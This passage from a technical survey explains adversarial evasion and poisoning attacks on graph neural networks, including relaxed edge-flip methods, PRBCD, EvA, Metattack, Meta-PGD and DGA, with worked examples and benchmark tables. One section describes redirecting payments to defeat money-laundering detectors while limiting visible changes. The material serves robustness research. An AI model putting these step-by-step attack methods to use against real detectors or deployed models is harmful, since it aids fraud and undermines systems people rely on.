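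Dividing every entry by 1.6 would also meet the budget, but the resulting point, (0.5625, 0.375, 0.0625), is further from the original. Division also leaves every small positive entry above 0, whereas subtraction sets the smallest ones to 0. Setting them to 0 is useful in a graph with millions of pairs, because the attacker wants a short list of edges.

If the clipped entries already fit within the budget, μ is 0. Otherwise, Xu and colleagues find μ by bisection, which halves the range of possible values at each step. In this example, the range is initially 1.8 wide, so 11 halvings locate μ to within 0.001.

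### Drawing a discrete graph

After the last step, many s_ij may still be fractions, which serve as flip probabilities. Xu and colleagues draw 20 discrete graphs from them, discard those that exceed the budget, and keep the one with the highest misclassification rate.

Each sampled perturbation must be checked against the budget because the relaxation enforces the budget only on average. If two pairs each have a flip probability of 0.5, the expected number of flips is 1, but a quarter of the draws flip both pairs and exceed a budget of one. The projected point (0.65, 0.35, 0) exceeds it almost as often, with both flips occurring in 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 23% of draws.

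If the probabilities add up to a whole-number budget, each draw has at least a 50% chance of staying within it, however many pairs are involved. The chance that none of the 20 draws is valid is therefore at most about one in a million. But valid draws often leave part of the budget unused. In the example with two probabilities of 0.5, a third of the valid draws make no change.

### The relaxation gap

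The relaxation gap is the difference between what an attack achieves in the relaxed problem and what it achieves after the attacker converts the solution to a discrete graph. It arises because a network's output on a fractional graph generally differs from its average output on the discrete graphs the attacker might sample.

In the three-node path, node 2 has a score of 0.141 if edge 1–2 is kept and −0.050 if it is deleted, so the average over the two possible graphs is 0.045. Half-deleting the edge gives a score of 0.070. The relaxed problem understates the attack's effect here because the first half of the deletion lowers the score less than the second.

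The relaxation can also make an attack look slightly stronger than it is. In the plain-averaging example from Liu and colleagues, a node has three neighbours of its own class and one of another, and the model's confidence in the correct class is 0.75. Adding a whole edge to a node of the other class lowers this to 0.60. Adding half an edge lowers it to 3/4.5 ≈ 0.667, which is below 0.675, the average of 0.75 and 0.60.

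Small differences in the scores can cause large differences in the number of mistakes. In two separate copies of the three-node path, lowering node 2's feature from 0.3 to 0.12 gives each copy of node 2 a score of 0.081. Half-deleting edge 1–2 in both copies then uses a total budget of 1 and lowers both scores to −0.002, so the relaxed attack causes two mistakes. With whole edges, the same budget allows only one deletion, which causes one mistake. Random draws that delete both edges also cause two mistakes, but they exceed the budget.

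No final choice of edges can eliminate the gap in this example, because the relaxed problem allows graphs that the real one doesn't. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring this error during an attack, which the attacker can do by comparing the loss on the fractional graph with the loss on the best valid draw.

### Relaxed and greedy attacks compared

In 2019, Xu and colleagues tested the method on a fixed GCN, changing at most 5% of the edges in Cora and CiteSeer. They measured the misclassification rate on 1,000 test nodes and averaged it over five data splits.

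| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE, a heuristic | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| greedy, one flip at a time | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| relaxed, cross-entropy loss | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| relaxed, Carlini–Wagner loss | 27.8% | 37.1% |

DICE deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them without using gradients. The greedy attack uses gradients but never undoes a flip. A relaxed attack can reduce an s_ij again if it becomes less useful, which may explain why it leads by 2.8 points on Cora. Xu and colleagues also propose a min-max version for networks that are retrained.

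Later experiments show that relaxed attacks do not always outperform greedy ones. On Cora-ML with 5% of the edges changed, Geisler and colleagues found a GCN accuracy of 77.1% under a greedy attack and 76.7% under a relaxed one when both used cross-entropy. When each used its best loss, the greedy attack was stronger, with an accuracy of 71.3% compared with 72.6% under the relaxed attack. The relaxed attack's perturbations transferred better to some other networks, though. With 10% of the edges changed, for example, a GCN that first replaces the graph with a low-rank approximation had an accuracy of 75.1% under the transferred greedy attack and 71.9% under the transferred relaxed one.

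### Attacking graphs with millions of nodes

The relaxation needs one variable for every pair of nodes, including the vast majority with no edge. PubMed has only 19,717 nodes, yet an attack based on its full adjacency matrix takes about 20 GB of memory. For Products, a graph of 2.4 million shop items, just storing the full matrix would take 24 TB, whereas a list of the existing edges takes 2.5 GB.

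Geisler and colleagues avoid this cost with projected randomised block coordinate descent (PRBCD). At any time, the attack stores a random block of b pairs and treats every other pair as unchanged. It works as follows:

1. Draw b pairs at random and set their flip probabilities to 0.
2. Compute the gradient for these pairs only, take a step, and project the probabilities back to the budget.
3. Keep the pairs that now have a positive probability and replace the rest with new random pairs. If more than half are positive, replace the half with the lowest probabilities.
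4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds. Then stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the remaining probabilities with smaller and smaller steps.
5. Draw discrete graphs from the probabilities of the best round and keep the most damaging one within the budget.

The extra memory grows with b, not with the number of possible pairs. The block must be larger than the budget because it has to contain every edge the attack will eventually flip.

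Most node pairs never enter the block. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran PRBCD on the arXiv citation graph, which has 169,000 nodes, with a block of a million pairs and 200 rounds of replacement. Even if every round had drawn only new pairs, the attack would have examined just 1.4% of the 14 billion possible pairs. This can be enough because many edges do similar damage. For example, an attacker who wants to connect a paper to another topic can choose from thousands of suitable papers.

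Using blocks does not weaken the attack on Cora-ML. The table shows a GCN's accuracy after an attack changes 10% of the edges. Its accuracy before the attack is 82.7%. The greedy attacks use masked cross-entropy, and the relaxed attacks use the tanh margin.

| | Greedy | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| all pairs | 64.1% | 66.2% |
| random blocks | 62.2% | 64.5% |

Block size matters more on larger graphs, though Geisler and colleagues found that running more rounds partly makes up for a small block. Training a GCN on arXiv for 500 epochs and attacking it for another 500 took less than two minutes in total. On Products, changing about 2% of the edges brought accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a network that ignores edges.

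Attacks on a single node can scale to even larger graphs. PPRGo replaces a graph neural network's repeated mixing between neighbours with a single step weighted by personalised PageRank, which measures how often random walks from one node visit another. Changing one node's edges alters only one row of the adjacency matrix, so a formula can give the new PageRank weights without recomputing the rest. The formula is differentiable, so the attacker can use it with fractional edges. Geisler and colleagues used this method to attack individual nodes in a graph of 111 million papers, using 11 GB of memory.

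Other attacks have adopted the same block method, including the poisoning attacks in *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023).

### The case for searching without gradients

In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) argued for abandoning gradients on discrete graphs, where PRBCD was still the standard gradient-based attack. Like Zügner and colleagues, they objected that a gradient can misjudge the effect of fully adding or deleting an edge. They added that a gradient treats each such flip separately, although the effect of two flips together can differ from the sum of their individual effects. They also objected that a gradient-based attack cannot directly minimise accuracy.

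The three-node path shows how flips can interact. Deleting edge 1–2 lowers node 2's score from 0.141 to −0.050, while adding edge 1–3 lowers it only to 0.133. Doing both gives −0.013, so an attacker with a budget of two does better with the deletion alone. On the original graph, adding edge 1–3 weakens the messages from both of node 2's neighbours. Once edge 1–2 is gone, adding edge 1–3 weakens only node 3's negative message, so node 2's score rises.

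This example is a problem for an attacker who computes the gradient once and makes both flips. A relaxed attack recomputes the gradient after every step. Once the weight of edge 1–2 falls below about 0.54, the gradient for edge 1–3 changes sign, and the attack starts to lower s₁₃ back towards 0. Repeated gradient steps can therefore account for some interactions, but the attack can still get stuck at a solution that no small change improves.

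EvA, short for evolutionary attack, replaces the gradient with a genetic algorithm. Each candidate is a list of edges to flip, no longer than the budget allows. The search starts with 1,024 random candidates and runs for 500 steps:

1. Apply each candidate's flips to the graph, run the network, and record its accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the better the candidate.
2. Keep the best candidates. Choose parents for new ones by comparing two random candidates at a time and taking the better.
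3. Combine sections of the two parents' lists into a new list.
4. Replace each flip in the new list with a random one with probability 1%. The replacement must touch a node under attack that the network still classifies correctly.

The method needs only the network's predictions, not its weights. It can also optimise quantities that have no useful gradient, such as the share of predictions that have a certificate.

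### How much stronger is EvA?

Akhondzadeh and colleagues report an additional drop in accuracy of about 11% on average compared with the best earlier attack. They don't say whether this is relative or in percentage points, but their detailed results fit percentage points. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML, which was 81.1% without an attack. The budget is a share of the edges at the nodes under attack.

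| Budget | PRBCD | EvA | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.4% | 74.8% | 1.6 |
| 2% | 73.2% | 69.0% | 4.2 |
| 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% | 13.5 |
| 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 16.5 |
| 15% | 52.7% | 37.7% | 15.0 |
| 20% | 47.2% | 35.4% | 11.8 |

The average difference is 10.5 points. As a percentage of PRBCD's own drop, the difference would be far more than 11%. At a 5% budget, for example, EvA lowers accuracy by 28.1 points and PRBCD by 14.6, so EvA's drop is almost twice as large.

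These results come from the inductive setting, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues prefer because a network that has memorised the clean graph could look robust without being so. In the transductive setting, EvA's advantage is much smaller at large budgets. A GCN on Cora-ML kept 58.7% to 60.8% accuracy under the three attacks they compared at a 15% budget, and 56.1% to 57.4% at 20%. In the inductive setting on a graph of Amazon computer products, EvA's lead over PRBCD ranged from 1.2 to 4.3 points.

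PRBCD also outperforms EvA in some cases. On arXiv with a budget of 1%, PRBCD lowered accuracy to 66.3%, compared with 66.9% for the basic version of EvA. In attacks on single nodes, PRBCD was better when it could flip only one edge, where there are no interactions between flips to exploit. EvA was better with more flips. With up to ten flips on Cora-ML, PRBCD failed to change the predictions of 16 of the attacked nodes, while EvA failed on only 2.

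Much of EvA's strength comes from its choice of objective. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran a basic genetic search with cross-entropy as the objective, accuracy on Cora-ML fell only to 78.9% at a budget of 5%. Using accuracy itself as the objective lowered it to 54.0%, and adding the targeted replacements in step 4 lowered it to 53.0%. The replacements helped more at a budget of 10%, where they lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 42.0%.

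But the objective can't explain all of EvA's lead over PRBCD, which already uses the tanh margin, because a genetic search with a margin-based loss did nearly as well as one that used accuracy directly. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest that EvA explores more widely, while PRBCD gets stuck at local optima. In line with this, EvA used more of its budget on well-connected nodes and nodes with large margins, while PRBCD concentrated more on easy targets.

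The problem may therefore lie more in how PRBCD searches than in the relaxation itself. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues split arXiv's target nodes into groups and attacked one group after another, both methods improved substantially. At a budget of 1%, the model's accuracy under EvA's attack fell from 66.9% to 61.1%. PRBCD remained weaker than EvA, but it found much better attacks than before using the same relaxation.

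### Evaluations, time and memory

One argument for relaxation is that it needs far fewer evaluations of the network. With the usual settings, PRBCD takes 600 gradient steps, while EvA evaluates 1,024 candidates in each of 500 steps, for a total of 512,000 evaluations. Even if one gradient step takes as much computation as three evaluations, EvA needs nearly 300 times as much computation as PRBCD.

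The difference in running time is much smaller. EvA's candidates don't depend on one another within a step, so the software can join many altered copies of the graph into one large, disconnected graph and evaluate them together. On PubMed, Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that the two attacks performed comparably when both ran for the same time, under a minute. With more time or memory, EvA kept improving, while PRBCD hardly did. The number of evaluations is therefore a weak reason to reject EvA if the attacker has a copy of the model and a powerful graphics processor.

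Memory is a more serious limit. Each candidate is only a list of flips and takes little space, but evaluating all 1,024 together means running the network on 1,024 copies of the graph, or 2.9 million nodes for Cora-ML. On larger graphs, the attacker has to use fewer candidates or evaluate fewer at a time, which takes longer. For arXiv, which has 169,000 nodes, Akhondzadeh and colleagues reduced the number of candidates to 45 and split the target nodes into 98 groups, with 300 steps for each. This still required about 1.3 million evaluations of the graph.

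The number of evaluations does matter when someone else runs the model and limits or charges for queries. EvA would need many queries, a drawback its inventors acknowledge. PRBCD needs gradients, so the attacker would have to compute the attack on a surrogate model. Relaxation has a clearer advantage when a defender needs a new attack at every step of adversarial training. For a one-off test of robustness, the tester can run both attacks and report the lower accuracy.

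### Parallel payments between accounts

The relaxation described so far assumes at most one edge between two nodes. This assumption fails for bank transactions because one account can pay another many times, and each payment has its own amount and date. Three payments from account 1 to account 2 would appear in an adjacency matrix as a single entry of 3. Lowering that entry to 2.6 wouldn't show which payment changed.

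*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi et al., 2026) solves this by relaxing the incidence matrix, which has one row per account and one column per payment. Each column contains −1 for the sender, 1 for the recipient and 0 for every other account. The attacker can redirect a payment to a new recipient but can't change its sender or add payments.

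For each payment j, the attack optimises a probability p_j of redirecting it and a set of probabilities Q_j for the possible new recipients. In the relaxed column, the original recipient's entry is 1 − p_j, and the entry for every other possible recipient i is p_j Q_ji. Suppose account 1 pays account 2, the probability of redirecting the payment is 0.4, and the new recipient would be account 3 with probability 0.75 or account 4 with probability 0.25. The column then changes from (−1, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

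The sum of the p_j has to stay within the budget, so the same kind of projection applies. The recipient probabilities come from a softmax, so they add up to 1. At the end, the attack samples the payments to redirect, then their new recipients, and keeps the most damaging of several valid results.

The graph neural network also has to handle payments with fractional edge weights. Some networks take the minimum or maximum over all incoming messages, which doesn't change smoothly as a payment's weight falls to zero. Heijmans and colleagues use a smooth approximation during the attack and the exact operation for the final test.

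Memory is again a problem because their synthetic test graph has 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments, which gives some 400 million combinations of payment and recipient. They adapt PRBCD to work with a random block of payments and only a few possible recipients for each.

On this synthetic graph, the network is meant to detect 11 patterns associated with money laundering, such as money moving in a circle. Heijmans and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect detector. Redirecting 10% of the payments lowered the average from 99% to 80%. For circles of five or six accounts, the figure fell from almost 100% to below 60%. Random redirection did less damage on average and rarely disturbed these longer circles.

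Heijmans and colleagues penalized changes to the number of circles of two or three accounts, because such changes might attract attention. A small penalty kept these counts much closer to their original values and weakened the attack by less than one point. A bank that monitors other statistics could still notice the attack.

They also used simulated bank data to test a more realistic attacker, who can redirect only criminal payments and only to other accounts involved in crime. When the attacker redirected up to 5% of these payments, the detection measure fell by less than 5% of its original value. At 50%, it fell by up to a fifth. These attacks are harder to carry out than the synthetic results suggest, since a criminal would have to reroute much of the operation to gain a substantial advantage. The simulated attacker also has full knowledge of the bank's model, which few criminals would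 have.

### Models with discrete components

A GCN accepts fractional edges without any changes, but many graph transformers do not. In these networks, each node can usually draw information from every other node, so the model needs another way to represent the graph's structure. Graphormer, for example, learns one vector for each possible number of neighbours and one value for each possible distance between two nodes, so it has no vector for a node of degree 1.5.

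An attacker therefore has to relax the model as well as the graph. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, set out three requirements for the relaxed model:

- It must give the same predictions as the original on every discrete graph.
- Its output must change continuously between discrete graphs and have a gradient almost everywhere.
- It must not need much more time or memory than the original.

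For a fractional degree, the relaxed model interpolates between the vectors for the two nearest whole numbers. If the attacker halves the weight of edge 1–2 in the three-node path, node 2's degree falls from 2 to 1.5 (Graphormer doesn't count self-loops), and the model uses the average of the vectors for degrees 1 and 2.

An edge with a weight near 0 should not create a shortcut between nodes, so when computing distances, Foth and colleagues give an edge of weight w a length of 1/w. A full edge has length 1, an edge of weight 0.8 has length 1.25, and an absent edge is infinitely long. They then find the shortest path and interpolate between the values for the whole-number distances on either side of its length. At length 1.25, for example, the relaxed model uses 75% of the value for distance 1 and 25% of the value for distance 2.

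This choice affects which edges the attack can find. Nodes 1 and 3 of the path are two steps apart, so a new edge between them shortens that distance only if its length is below 2, which requires a weight above 0.5. Until then, the distance contributes nothing to the gradient for edge 1–3, and any gradient must come from other parts of the model, such as the interpolated degrees.

A relaxation can satisfy all three requirements and still be useless. If the attacker used C ∘ S² (squaring each entry of S) instead of C ∘ S, every discrete graph would stay the same, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. But the slope of s² is 0 at s = 0, so a gradient attack starting from the clean graph, where S = 0, would never change it. An attack on a relaxed model may therefore fail because the relaxation is poor, not because the model is robust.

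Foth and colleagues built relaxations for five graph transformers and found that some were even more fragile than ordinary GNNs. In attacks that add nodes to graphs of how news spreads online, changes amounting to 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy. For each budget, they report the strongest of nine attacks, so a model is less likely to look robust just because one relaxation was poor.

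## Attacks on training as two nested optimisations

When an attacker poisons a graph, every change to the data also changes the model weights that the owner learns, so the attacker's search has the owner's training nested inside it as a second optimisation.

### The bilevel problem

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, were the first to attack the overall accuracy of a graph neural network through its training. With the attacker maximising, their problem is to

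maximise L_atk(θ*, G′) over the allowed graphs G′, where θ* minimises L_train(θ, G′) over the weights θ.

L_train is the owner's loss on the labelled nodes. The attacker wants the network to misclassify the unlabelled nodes but doesn't know their true labels, so Zügner and Günnemann propose two substitutes for L_atk. One is the loss on the labelled nodes, because a network that fits its training data badly will probably do badly on other nodes too. The other is the loss on the unlabelled nodes, using the predictions of a model trained on the clean graph as labels.

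Since each candidate flip needs its own training run, testing all of Cora-ML's 3,946,645 pairs of nodes once would take almost four million runs. If the edges can take real values, one derivative estimates the effect of all these flips together. This meta-gradient has two terms:

dL_atk/dG = ∂L_atk/∂G + (∂L_atk/∂θ)(dθ*/dG).

The first term is the direct effect of the change on the predictions, with the weights held fixed. An evasion attacker needs only this term. The second term is the indirect effect, which depends on how the change alters the trained weights and how those weights affect the attacker's loss.

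The indirect term, like the direct one, needs continuous data. The owner could train on a graph with an edge of weight 0.99 instead of 1, and the trained parameters θ* would be slightly different. The derivative dθ*/dG is the rate at which θ* changes with the graph. The same holds for real-valued features.

### A regression with one weight

The smallest useful example has a single weight and no graph. The owner has one training input z = 1 with label 1, and fits the prediction θz by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights:

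L_train = ½(θz − 1)² + ½ · 0.5 · θ².

The solution is θ* = z/(z² + 0.5), which is 0.667 at z = 1. Its derivative is

dθ*/dz = (0.5 − z²)/(z² + 0.5)² = −0.222,

so a slightly larger training input gives a slightly smaller weight.

Suppose the owner then applies the model to a test input of 1, whose true label is also 1. The prediction is 0.667. The attacker can change z but not the test input, so the direct term is zero and z affects the loss only through the weight. With the attack loss ½(θ* − 1)², the meta-gradient is (−0.333) × (−0.222) = 0.074, which is positive, so the attacker raises z to increase the loss. Raising z to 1.1 lowers the prediction to 0.643. An attacker who treated the weight as a constant would get a gradient of zero and would not change z.

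In a GCN, labelled and unlabelled nodes belong to the same graph, so changing an edge often has both a direct and an indirect effect.

### Unrolled training and implicit differentiation

A neural network has no formula for θ*, so the attacker has to find dθ*/dG some other way. Unrolling treats training as a long but ordinary calculation. If the owner uses gradient descent with step size α, each step is

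θ_(t+1) = θ_t − α ∂L_train/∂θ,

and the attacker differentiates every step with respect to the graph, remembering that θ_t itself depends on the graph. Automatic differentiation does this by working backwards from the last step to the first.

Implicit differentiation uses only the end of training. At an optimum, ∂L_train/∂θ = 0. This equation must still hold after a small change to the graph and the resulting change in the weights, which gives

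dθ*/dG = −H⁻¹ ∂²L_train/∂θ∂G,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. In the ridge example, H is z² + 0.5 = 1.5 and the mixed derivative is 2zθ* − 1 = 0.333, so the formula gives −0.333/1.5 = −0.222, as before.

The two methods agree if training runs to the end, but can differ a lot if it stops early. The table shows gradient descent on the ridge example, starting from θ = 0 with a step size of 0.4. The last column applies the implicit formula to the partly trained weight.

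| Steps | Weight | Unrolled derivative | Implicit formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.624 | 0.05 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.650 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| 8 | 0.666 | −0.215 | −0.222 |
| exact optimum | 0.667 | −0.222 | −0.222 |

After three steps the weight is within 7% of its final value, but the unrolled derivative, 0.05, still has the wrong sign. An attacker who stopped there would lower z. Lowering it to 0.9 gives a fully trained weight of 0.687, which improves the owner's test prediction. The derivative is correct for an owner who also stops after three steps, but not for one who trains to the end.

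Unrolling therefore requires a good guess about how the owner trains the model, including the starting weights, the step size and the number of steps. It also takes a lot of memory and time. For N nodes, T training steps and |θ| weights, Zügner and Günnemann give memory use of order N² + T|θ| and a running time of order T·N².

Implicit differentiation uses only the final weights, so its memory use doesn't grow with T. The attacker solves one linear system, Hv = ∂L_atk/∂θ, and can reuse v for every edge. For the linear surrogate on Cora-ML, which has 2,879 × 7 = 20,153 weights, H would have about 406 million entries. Iterative solvers avoid storing H because they use only its products with vectors.

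The formula requires a stronger assumption about training, which must have reached a point where the gradient is zero and H has an inverse. Without a penalty on the weights, H has no inverse in this example. If 10% of Cora-ML's nodes have labels, each of the 281 labelled nodes adds curvature in at most six directions, so at most 1,686 of the 20,153 directions have curvature. A ridge penalty adds curvature in all of them. A GCN with ReLUs can also have many optima, and the formula describes only how one of them moves. Metattack, Meta-PGD and DGA, the three main graph attacks of this kind, all use unrolling or an approximation to it that takes less computation.

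### When the problem becomes min-max

The indirect term can disappear altogether. Suppose the attacker's loss is exactly the owner's training loss, on the same nodes. The attacker then maximises the quantity that the owner minimises:

maximise over G′ the minimum over θ of L_train(θ, G′).

At an exact inner optimum, ∂L_train/∂θ = 0. The indirect term contains this factor, so it is zero however strongly the weights depend on the graph. The attacker can therefore retrain the model, hold the weights fixed and take an ordinary gradient with respect to the graph.

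In the ridge example, the minimum training loss is 0.25/(z² + 0.5), and its slope at z = 1 is −0.222. (This equals dθ*/dz only by coincidence.) The direct term alone, θ*(θ*z − 1) = 0.667 × (−0.333) = −0.222, gives the full slope, but only because the attacker's loss exactly matches the training loss. If the attacker's loss omits the ridge penalty, the true slope is −0.148, while the direct term is still −0.222.

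An attacker who maximises the owner's training loss can also change z in the wrong direction for increasing test error. The slope of the training loss with respect to z is −0.222, so a min-max attacker lowers z. But raising z is what increases the test error, as calculated earlier. High training loss is often a reasonable sign of poor generalisation, but not in this case.

Xu and colleagues solve the min-max problem for edges by alternating between several gradient steps on the model weights to lower the loss (20 in their experiments) and one step of their relaxed edge attack with those weights held fixed. At the end they sample a discrete graph, as in the evasion version. The table shows the percentage of test nodes misclassified after changes to 5% of the edges, for a fixed GCN and for the retrained GCN that the alternating procedure produces. Meta-Self is a version of Metattack.

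| Attack | Cora, fixed | Cora, retrained | CiteSeer, fixed | CiteSeer, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Self | 22.7 | 29.6 | 31.2 | 39.7 |
| min-max, cross-entropy | 26.4 | 30.8 | 34.1 | 37.5 |
| min-max, Carlini–Wagner | 26.0 | 30.5 | 34.7 | 39.6 |

Without an attack, the fixed model misclassifies 18.2% of nodes on Cora and 28.9% on CiteSeer. The min-max attack looks competitive with Meta-Self, but Xu and colleagues call the retrained comparison "not quite fair". The alternating procedure may leave the weights badly trained, in which case some mistakes come from poor training rather than the altered edges.

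Mujkanovic and colleagues later reported that the alternating scheme is weaker than computing an evasion attack and training a new model on the result. The ridge example suggests a possible reason. Each graph step ignores the indirect term, which is safe only if both optimisations use the same loss and the inner one has converged. In practice, the model's owner trains on a few labelled nodes (140 in the Cora experiment) while the attacker targets the rest, so the two losses differ.

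### Metattack

Zügner and Günnemann's attack, Metattack, keeps the indirect term and changes one edge at a time. The attacker knows the graph, the features and the training labels but not the owner's model, and uses the linear two-layer surrogate instead.

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and use its predictions as labels for the unlabelled nodes.
2. Draw new random starting weights and train the surrogate on the current graph for 100 steps.
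3. Work backwards through those steps to get the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
4. Reverse the sign for existing edges, since these can only be deleted, and flip the pair with the highest score. Skip any flip that would isolate a node or visibly alter the distribution of degrees.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

This is a gradient-ranked attack, because the surrogate never trains on a fractional edge. Meta-Self uses the predicted labels from step 1. Meta-Train uses the loss on the labelled nodes, so it doesn't need step 1.

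Zügner and Günnemann compared these with a first-order attack that retrains the surrogate before each flip but uses only the direct term. They also tested an approximation, A-Meta-Train, which adds up the direct gradients from all the training steps and so does not need to store the training history. The table gives the percentage of nodes that a newly trained GCN misclassifies when 5% of the edges change. PolBlogs is a network of political blogs.

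| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| first-order | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| DICE, a heuristic | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| A-Meta-Train | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

The first-order attack hardly works, so most of Metattack's strength seems to come from the indirect term. A separate experiment supports this. Zügner and Günnemann altered 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, trained weights on the clean and poisoned graphs, and tested each set of weights on both graphs. Weights trained on the clean graph had an accuracy of 85% on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one. Weights trained on the poisoned graph reached only 52% on the clean graph. The altered edges therefore do most of their damage by changing the weights learned in training.

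Meta-Train outperforms the first-order attack, even though the min-max argument implies that its indirect term should vanish. That argument applies only at an exact optimum, which 100 steps may not reach. A linear model with 2,879 features can also fit 281 labelled nodes almost perfectly, in which case the direct gradient of the training loss is close to zero too. Even a small indirect term can then determine which edge ranks first.

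Poisoning 5% of CiteSeer's edges made a GCN less accurate than a logistic regression that ignored the graph and used only the node features. About 80% of Metattack's edge flips on Cora-ML were additions, mostly between nodes of different classes. This pattern alone doesn't explain the damage, because DICE follows it too, with access to all the true labels, and does far less harm.

The attack is considerably weaker when the attacker knows less about the graph. When the attacker saw only a subgraph with 30% of the nodes and changed 10% of the edges, a GCN's error rate rose from 16.6% to 21.2% on Cora-ML but barely changed on CiteSeer, from 28.5% to 28.7%.

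### How many steps to unroll

Unrolling only 10 steps instead of 100 has mixed effects on Metattack, although the ridge example suggests it would ruin the attack. With Meta-Self at a 5% budget, the shorter unrolling weakened the attack on two datasets, lowering a GCN's error rate from 34.6% to 29.9% on CiteSeer and from 22.5% to 17.4% on PolBlogs. But on Cora-ML the error rate rose from 24.5% to 29.7%. Across three kinds of target model and three datasets, the short version did less damage in five cases and more in four.

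One possible reason is that sign errors matter less here than in the ridge example. Metattack uses only the top-ranked edge, and an approximate gradient can rank a harmful edge first even when many other entries are wrong. The usual benefit of more steps is still plausible, but the attacker has to check it on each dataset by training new models on the poisoned graph.

On CiteSeer, Zügner and Günnemann let the attack flip either an edge or a binary feature at each step, whichever had the higher meta-gradient, up to a total of 10% of the number of edges. The error rate was 37.2%, compared with 38.6% when only edges could change. An optimal attack would do at least as well with more options, so either the meta-gradients overestimated the effect of some feature flips or the difference is noise. Each figure is uncertain by about one point, so both explanations are possible. An attack on real-valued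 features would also need a size for each step and a limit on how many features can change at once.

### Meta-PGD

Metattack never goes back on a flip. Mujkanovic and colleagues remove this restriction by combining the meta-gradient with the relaxed edge attack. Their Meta-PGD gives each pair of nodes a flip probability between 0 and 1. In each round the attacker:

1. trains the model from the start on the fractional graph
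2. differentiates the attack loss through the whole training run
3. moves all the probabilities along this meta-gradient
4. projects them back to the budget.

After the last round, the attacker samples 100 discrete graphs within the budget and keeps the one with the highest attack loss. The attack differs from the evasion version only in that the function the attacker differentiates includes training.

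Mujkanovic and colleagues found that Meta-PGD is often stronger than Metattack, and that attacks using meta-gradients almost always beat evasion attacks transferred to training. Meta-PGD also takes more care to run. The optimisation can stall if all probabilities start at zero, so they sometimes start from a perturbed graph produced by an attack on another model. Controlling the randomness in the training loop also sometimes helps. Against one defence, perturbations from an ordinary evasion attack worked only if the model's owner trained with the same random seed as the attacker. They solved this by computing the attack on several models with different seeds, choosing one model at random for each step.

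Metattack needs one unrolled training run per flip, so changing 5% of Cora-ML's edges takes 399 runs, or 39,900 training steps. Meta-PGD needs one run per round, and the attacker can choose the number of rounds independently of the budget. However, executing Metattack once also produces the attack for every smaller budget. For example, the first 80 flips are the attack at 1%. Meta-PGD must be rerun for each budget because the relaxed solution for 80 flips may not be part of the one for 399.

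### DGA

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, cut the cost further by avoiding repeated training. Their Differentiable Graph Attack (DGA) learns a score for every pair of nodes and works as follows:

1. Train the surrogate once, on the clean graph.
2. Sample a sparse graph from the current scores, with a few edges per node.
3. Take one training step on that graph, starting from the surrogate's clean weights.
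4. Compute the gradient of the attack loss after this step, and use it to update the scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Then draw the required number of flips from the pairs whose scores have changed most, do this several times, and keep the most harmful set.

The paper describes updating the graph and the surrogate together, but its algorithm carries over only the graph's scores from one round to the next and starts every round from the same clean weights.

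The accuracy of the derivative from a single training step depends heavily on where the step starts. In the ridge example, a step of size 0.4 from the optimum θ* = 0.667, instead of from 0, gives a derivative of −0.4 × 0.333 = −0.133, which has the right sign and is 60% of the true value. Near the optimum, unrolling one step roughly approximates implicit differentiation, with the step size in place of H⁻¹. The approximation gets worse as the altered graph moves away from the clean one on which the surrogate was trained.

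DGA has two variants. DGA-FDA estimates the indirect term by comparing gradients at two slightly different sets of weights, and DGA-FOA drops it. The table compares DGA-FOA with Meta-Self by the accuracy of a newly trained GCN.

| Dataset | Clean | Meta-Self, 1% | DGA-FOA, 1% | Meta-Self, 5% | DGA-FOA, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 71.8% | 71.5% | 68.8% | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Cora | 83.6% | 82.1% | 79.9% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
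| PolBlogs | 95.0% | 85.0% | 91.3% | 76.4% | 87.0% |

On the two citation graphs, DGA is a stronger attack than Meta-Self at a budget of 1% and equal or weaker at 5%. On PolBlogs it is much weaker at both budgets. *Everything Perturbed All at Once* counts DGA as the best or nearly the best attack in eight of nine comparisons, but those eight include second places on PolBlogs that are six to nine points behind Meta-Self.

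At a 5% budget on Cora, DGA-FOA took 15 seconds and used 1.6 GB of graphics memory, while Meta-Self took 172 seconds and used 22 GB. On PolBlogs, DGA-FOA took 13 seconds and Meta-Self took 225. DGA's running time doesn't depend on the budget, whereas Metattack's grows with each flip.

DGA-FOA, the variant without the indirect term, did better in seven of the nine comparisons. Apart from its single training step, it is close to an evasion attack on a trained surrogate, so its success at small budgets seems to conflict with the failure of first-order Metattack. Unlike Metattack, however, DGA optimises all the edges together and samples several final graphs. First-order Metattack may have been weak partly because it was greedy. The indirect term looks more valuable at larger budgets and on PolBlogs, where Meta-Self has its clearest lead.

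### A bias towards labelled nodes

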